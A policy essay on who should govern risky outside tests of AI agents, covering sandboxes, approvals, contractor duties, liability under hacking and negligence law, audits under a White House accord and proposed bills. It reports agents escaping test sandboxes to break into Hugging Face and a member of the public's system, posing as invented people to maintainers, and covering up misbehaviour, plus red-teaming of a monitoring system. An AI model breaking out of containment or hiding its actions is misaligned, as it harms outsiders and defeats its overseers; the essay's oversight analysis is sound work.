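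When a large developer hires a small contractor, the developer should pay for whatever the contractor can't afford, including an independent check of the sandbox and people to watch the alarms at night. Otherwise a large developer could avoid its own standards by hiring a firm too small to meet them. If the contractor also works for the developer's rivals, a faulty scenario can lead several companies' models to target the same outsider, as probably happened with Irregular.

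| | Start-up, weak model, offline | Nonprofit, open-weight agent, live internet | Contractor, pre-release model, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the agent do if it ignored its instructions? | Very little | Break into poorly protected systems or deceive people | Possibly more than any public model |
| Whom could it reach? | Nobody | Almost anyone, unless a firewall limits it | Nobody, if the sandbox holds |
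| Who could stop it? | The start-up | The nonprofit, and its hosting company if it uses one | The contractor and the developer |
| Who should approve it? | The founder | A panel or reviewer outside the team | The developer, and a senior leader at the contractor after an independent check |
| Who should get notice? | Nobody | The hosting company; the clinics, through labelled traffic | The contractor's review committee |
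| Who has duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act? | Nobody, if the model is below the threshold | Not the nonprofit | The developer |

### Which duties should shrink with size?

Duties that protect outsiders from an agent should depend on the hazard, not on the size of the developer or tester. These duties include maintaining a firewall and a working stop button, getting an independent check before a dangerous run, getting permission from a target's owner, and calling anyone the agent has harmed. If an agent harms a clinic, the clinic needs that call within the hour, and even a small staff can make it.

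Paperwork, review arrangements and fees can depend on an organization's size. A large developer can publish a long safety framework and update it every year, while the nonprofit could write a two-page plan and keep it on file. A large tester can have its own review committee, and a small one can borrow a reviewer for an afternoon. Under the RAISE Act, only large developers will have to share the cost of the state office that administers the law.

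The smaller a developer or tester is, the more help it should get. A government or a group of developers could build a good sandbox, have experts attack it, and give it away with a template for the test plan. That would probably protect more outsiders than asking a hundred small groups to build their own. A flaw in the shared sandbox would affect everyone who used it, so its makers would need a quick way to warn them.

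Even with help, some small teams won't be able to run some tests safely, and they shouldn't run them. The resulting loss of independent research should be fairly small, because most independent research involves questioning a chatbot or testing an agent in a sealed sandbox, and neither needs much approval. The loss would be larger if governments or developers used "hazard" as an excuse to restrict work that embarrasses them, so whoever sets the rules should define the word by things a tester can check, such as whether the agent can reach the internet.

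Small testers also have more reason than large ones to be cautious. If the nonprofit's agent deletes a clinic's appointments, the nonprofit may have no money to pay for the damage. Insurance could cover the damage, at a premium that depends on what the agent can do and which systems it can reach. If the pair can't afford the premium for a week of testing on the live internet, they can still run the agent on saved copies of the clinics' pages.

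## Who sets these norms, and what happens when they are broken?

Most rules about risky tests have come from someone who controls a thing the tester needs, usually the model, and sets conditions for providing it. An insurer, for example, sets a rule when it refuses to cover a nonprofit's week of testing on the live internet, even though no legislature asked it to. The people an agent might harm have had very little say because they control nothing the tester needs.

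### How a precaution becomes compulsory

No law requires testers to keep agents off the internet by default. AISI adopted this precaution as its own policy for cyber tests after July 2026, and Anthropic made it a condition for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, recommends a version of it. A tester that leaves the connection open might therefore be ignoring its own policy, breaching an agreement or breaking no rule, depending on whose model it is testing.

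The table lists the usual stages. A practice can skip some of them or go through them in a different order.

| Stage | Example in December 2026 | Who writes it | What a tester risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester's own policy | AISI's rule on internet access | The tester | Embarrassment |
| Contract condition | Anthropic's practices for testing partners | The developer | Losing the model |
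| Industry guidance | The Frontier Model Forum's reports | Developers together | Very little directly |
| Government guidance | The Australian advice on testing environments | A security agency | A harder time defending itself after an accident |
| Formal standard | None yet on containing an agent under test | A standards body | Failing an audit or losing a customer |
| Law | None on containment in outside tests, though general laws on hacking apply | A legislature | A lawsuit or prosecution |

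Private rules can become law, as happened with card payments. In 2004 the big card companies published a shared security standard for businesses that handle card data, and shops followed it because their contracts required it. In 2009 Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the standard. Anthropic's practices could also become law, which is a good reason to fix their gaps now. For example, they cover the sandbox in detail but leave open who contacts the clinic.

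Guidance can also affect a court case before any legislature adopts it. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither crew heard the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court might similarly reject a tester's defense that everyone left internet access on during tests. Since the Australian advice of November, the tester would also have to explain why it ignored a government's published warning.

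In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes what member companies do or are considering, and adds that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". The Forum also published briefs on incident reporting in May 2026 and on security for agents in June. OpenAI is a founding member, and its break-in at Hugging Face happened about five weeks after the second brief, so a lack of written advice was probably not the main problem.

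AISI's programme on best practice is at an earlier stage. On 22 September the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, setting out the practices it considers most urgent, partly because risks now appear while developers are still building a model. AISI says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", and that the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards. Until then, the practices will bind a tester only if someone else adopts them, such as a developer in a contract or an auditor in a checklist.

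AISI names its American counterpart as a fellow technical authority. That body has been renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the new name doesn't in itself give it any power over testers.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's task force met the signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan, each company then committed to the following:

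- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. This order has a practical benefit, since an auditor who arrives early can object to a weak draft. But each company writes its own standards, so a company whose standards allowed open internet access in cyber tests could still pass its audit. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

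The Accord has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House has sent mixed signals about whether that will change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it is considering giving the agreement legal force. But at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

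A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company lies about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer would risk action if it advertised an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it openly admitted missing a deadline.

For the clinic, the Accord's value depends on what the auditors check. The dated commitments cover the six companies' own models and controls. They don't mention outside testers or apply to developers that didn't sign, such as Amazon. An auditor who wanted to protect outsiders could ask for a list of every organisation that has a model with reduced safeguards, pick five, and try to open a public website from those organisations' test machines. This check would take a few days and could have caught the mistake at Irregular.

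### Losing the model, the account or the grant

A developer can punish a tester faster than any court because it controls access to the model. It doesn't have to prove intent or measure the damage, and the punishment works even on a tester with no money. Anthropic's pause in outside cyber evaluations after the July incidents stopped careful testers along with careless ones. That was reasonable for a few weeks, while nobody knew how widespread the problem was, but it would be a poor permanent policy.

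A developer that dislikes a tester's findings could use a minor breach of the sandbox rules as a pretext for withdrawing access. Governments can interfere too, as the White House reportedly did in September when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Withdrawing access also has no effect on a tester who has already downloaded the weights.

Harsh punishment also discourages testers from finding and reporting their own accidents. Anthropic found its incidents by reading old transcripts, and a small tester that expects to lose its access may decide not to read its own. American aviation partly solves this problem with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. If pilots who break a rule by accident send it a report within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty, though not for deliberate violations or crimes. A developer could similarly promise that a tester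 that reports an accident within the hour would have to stop its riskiest tests but would keep its access for ordinary ones while the two sides investigated.

To prevent abuse, the agreement should also list the grounds for withdrawing access, require the developer to give written reasons, and let someone outside the company hear an appeal. The developer would still need to be able to cut off a runaway agent immediately, but it should have to justify keeping the tester out afterwards.

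Websites can suspend accounts, as GitHub did with the account AISI's agent had created. A suspension may end one conversation with a fake person, but an agent that has opened one account can often open another. A wider ban can affect people who did nothing wrong, as happened when the Linux kernel's maintainers banned the whole University of Minnesota.

Funders can influence how tests are run through the conditions they attach to grants. A foundation could require a review committee before it funds tests of agents, much as American health funders require biosafety committees. AISI could do the same, since it gives grants as well as running tests. The condition should apply before the test, because taking back a grant after an accident may leave the tester unable to pay for the clean-up.

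Anyone who breaks these norms risks their reputation, but the penalty falls unevenly. AISI published its faulty prompts and the number of times its agents went out of scope, and critics used both against it. A tester that deleted its logs and said nothing would have attracted no criticism. Reporters and funders can correct for this a little by asking all testers, including those that have never announced an incident, how they search for incidents.

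### Could the clinic sue?

The clinic's most obvious claim in the United States would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. A victim who sues usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in counts toward that loss, so a company like Hugging Face could probably meet the threshold easily, but a maintainer who lost a weekend arguing with invented people probably couldn't.

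Both would face the Act's requirement that somebody intentionally accessed the computer. The Act also rules out suits under it over the negligent design of software. The clinic would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which requires it to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm, but not that anyone wanted the agent to break in. A written approval, a firewall test and a recorded shutdown drill would help the tester show that it took reasonable care, and not having them would weaken its defense.

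Negligence claims are also difficult because courts in many American states are reluctant to award damages to strangers for purely financial losses, and English courts take a similar view. A patient hurt because the agent deleted an urgent appointment would have a stronger claim than the clinic would for the cost of hiring security consultants. Irish patients might also seek compensation under the GDPR for the copied records, though they would have to show which organisation was responsible for the data at that point.

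The clinic would collect very little of a €400,000 judgment against two researchers unless they were insured, so its lawyers would look for a way to sue the developer as well. The developer would reply that the nonprofit chose the sandbox and ran the agent. The contract between the developer and the nonprofit may settle how they divide the damages.

If any victim has sued over the summer's tests, the suit has attracted little attention. Companies in Hugging Face's position may choose not to sue because they want the developer's help in working out what happened, as Hugging Face had from OpenAI, and a lawsuit tends to make engineers on both sides stop talking to each other.

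### Is it a crime if nobody told the agent to do it?

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had been criminally charged over OpenAI's agents as of 13 October 2026. Mills also reports that the break-ins at Hugging Face and, later, at an Australian government health website had led California's attorney general to open an inquiry. State attorneys general can often use consumer law, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hack a computer.

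Prosecutors have a harder job, because an agent isn't a legal person and they would have to charge a company or one of its employees and show that the accused intended the access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the agents had no instructions to target Hugging Face, and METR's investigation is consistent with that. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack the targets in a benchmark, but that is not the same as intending them to break into Hugging Face.

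A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's staff were wilfully blind. American courts can treat people as knowing something if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. The strongest evidence would be OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, after agents had escaped once. But OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, which looks more like overconfidence than deliberate avoidance. The argument would be stronger against a company that kept testing after three escapes without checking for more.

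The case would be stronger still against someone who was watching. Suppose a researcher sees the agent enter the clinic's database, realises that the clinic is real, and lets the agent continue out of curiosity. From that moment, the researcher has chosen to use an agent that is inside somebody else's computer. A defence lawyer could still argue that the researcher only failed to stop it, but few juries would be sympathetic.

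British law raises much the same problem. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must prove that a person caused a computer to perform some function, intended to gain access to a program or data, and knew that the access was unauthorised. AISI's staff intended their agents to break into a simulated network that AISI controlled. Nobody at AISI appears to have known when one agent briefly got into the isolated environment of a member of the public.

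Under section 3, which covers damage, someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act can be guilty if they were reckless about whether it would impair a computer. American law has a similar offence for intentionally breaking in and recklessly causing damage. Neither offence covers a tester who was reckless about whether the agent would break in, which is the most natural description of what went wrong in 2026.

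An older English case might help with the researcher who keeps watching a runaway agent instead of stopping it. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress on fire, and moved to another room. He was guilty because he had started the danger by accident and then done nothing about it. It is unclear whether a court would apply that reasoning to a runaway agent.

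Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds that existing American law may offer no clear answer, whether under the hacking statute or the FTC's rules. Senators discussed the problem at a hearing on 30 September, where Josh Hawley's support for liability put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

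A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest description of the bill's liability tests. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

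In the clinic test, the nonprofit is the operator, and it would probably escape liability. It thought the firewall would hold, so it didn't know the agent would do any damage. The developer would be more likely to be held liable. It knew the model could hack, since that was the reason for the test, and it had switched off the filters itself. The outcome would depend on whether the sandbox counted as a reasonable precaution and whether the developer had checked it.

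That seems a little backwards, because the nonprofit built the sandbox and could have tested it that afternoon. A better bill would hold whoever runs the agent to the same standard of reasonable care. It should also protect a tester that took good precautions and reported the accident quickly. Otherwise, the threat of prison will drive small testers away and discourage the rest from reporting accidents. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors couldn't use the bill against anyone for the summer's break-ins.

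### Testers who depend on the companies they judge

Developers choose most of the testers who examine their unreleased models, and they decide how much those testers see. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research. A tester that depends on developers in this way can be honest and still be reluctant to antagonize them.

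The Accord could repeat the problem with auditors. If the security chief who approved a risky test also chooses the auditor and can decline to renew the contract, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Enron's auditor had a similar conflict because it also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, and banned the auditor from selling that company most kinds of consulting. AI companies could adopt both rules without waiting for a law, since the Accord already has an independent board committee review compliance.

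According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), outside auditors raise fewer doubts about independence than in-house ones but expose more secrets. This trade-off is less severe when checking a sandbox, because the network logs and firewall rules the auditor needs would not help a rival build a better model.

AISI has a different conflict of interest. It had an accident while testing models, and it now wants to help define good practice for the companies whose models it tests. It could be tempted to present its own new sandbox as the standard. It also relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, so it has a reason to avoid proposing rules they would strongly oppose. But having had to explain its agent's actions to GitHub, it may write better rules than an institute without that experience.

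METR, which is due to review AISI's incident, also lists AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. To hear from people outside this small group, AISI could publish its draft practices and invite comments from open-source maintainers, hosting companies and people who run small computer systems. They have no models to lend or withhold, and they know the burden of dealing with malicious patches outside working hours.

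### Should the government send in examiners?

Many proposals in Washington would take the choice of examiners away from the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short paper that a newsletter from the news outlet NOTUS linked to on 17 November, has one of the simplest versions. It reads like a politician's proposal, but it names no author and nothing else in it establishes whose it is, so readers can't check what interests lie behind it.

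The paper first proposes a common hazard scale, modelled on the levels American agencies use for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Agencies would set the levels, match safeguards to each, check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers with full access to models and facilities. The paper compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee production inside weapons factories. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to disclose known risks and incidents, and those that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

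A hazard scale would be useful to testers as well as developers. If an agency had banned open internet access for level-three models during cyber tests, AISI would have had to notice when its models reached that level. The rest of the plan would do less for the clinic. The examiners would concentrate on national security and might not be interested in 340 stolen patient records. They would also be at the developer's offices in California while the nonprofit ran its agent in New York.

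Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, proposes a more detailed scheme. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for government-set safety standards with mandatory, independent audits. ARI argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented it.

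In a hypothetical example from ARI, a company tells the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Examiners already working inside the company pass on the notice, and specialists from a national laboratory come to test the model. Forty-five days is more notice than any current American law requires. But OpenAI was only testing the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so its lawyers might have argued that the 45 days had not yet begun. A notice rule meant to prevent escapes has to apply from the first risky test.

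Separating the specialists from the resident examiners is a sensible precaution, because people who share an office with a company can come to adopt its views. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. Rotating the examiners between companies would help, though AI developers would worry about examiners taking knowledge of their work to competitors.

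Examiners also need records they can trust. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the OpenAI incident and wider patterns in agent risks. A week later, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as any other critical security system, because agents have begun covering up misbehaviour. In separate work, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. For the clinic test, sending a copy of the network log to a machine the agent cannot reach would be a fairly cheap remedy.

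Members of Congress have proposed several ways to regulate AI. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, House members proposed letting the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Senator Maria Cantwell's plan calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

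*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on the most capable models by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In most of the 2026 cases, the danger to outsiders arose during tests, so a rule about release would have come too late to protect them. The regulator would need separate authority over testing, including tests by organisations that don't make models.

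One objection is that the government isn't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a similar point about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It argued that the proposal lists duties, such as outside audits, without spelling out the steps that have to come first. Requiring an audit of every sandbox would do little good while hardly anyone is qualified to audit one and there is no agreed standard for a good one. Congress could first pay to train auditors and build a shared test sandbox, then make the audits compulsory a year later.

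Another objection is that differing state laws are costly and confusing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes this case for a single federal law that overrides state ones. ARI's letter asks Congress to leave states free to go further, and none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Londono is right about the cost, especially for a two-person nonprofit that can't afford a lawyer in each state. But a single weak law would be worse for the clinic than several uneven ones, and a federal form that every state accepted would remove much of the paperwork without lowering standards.
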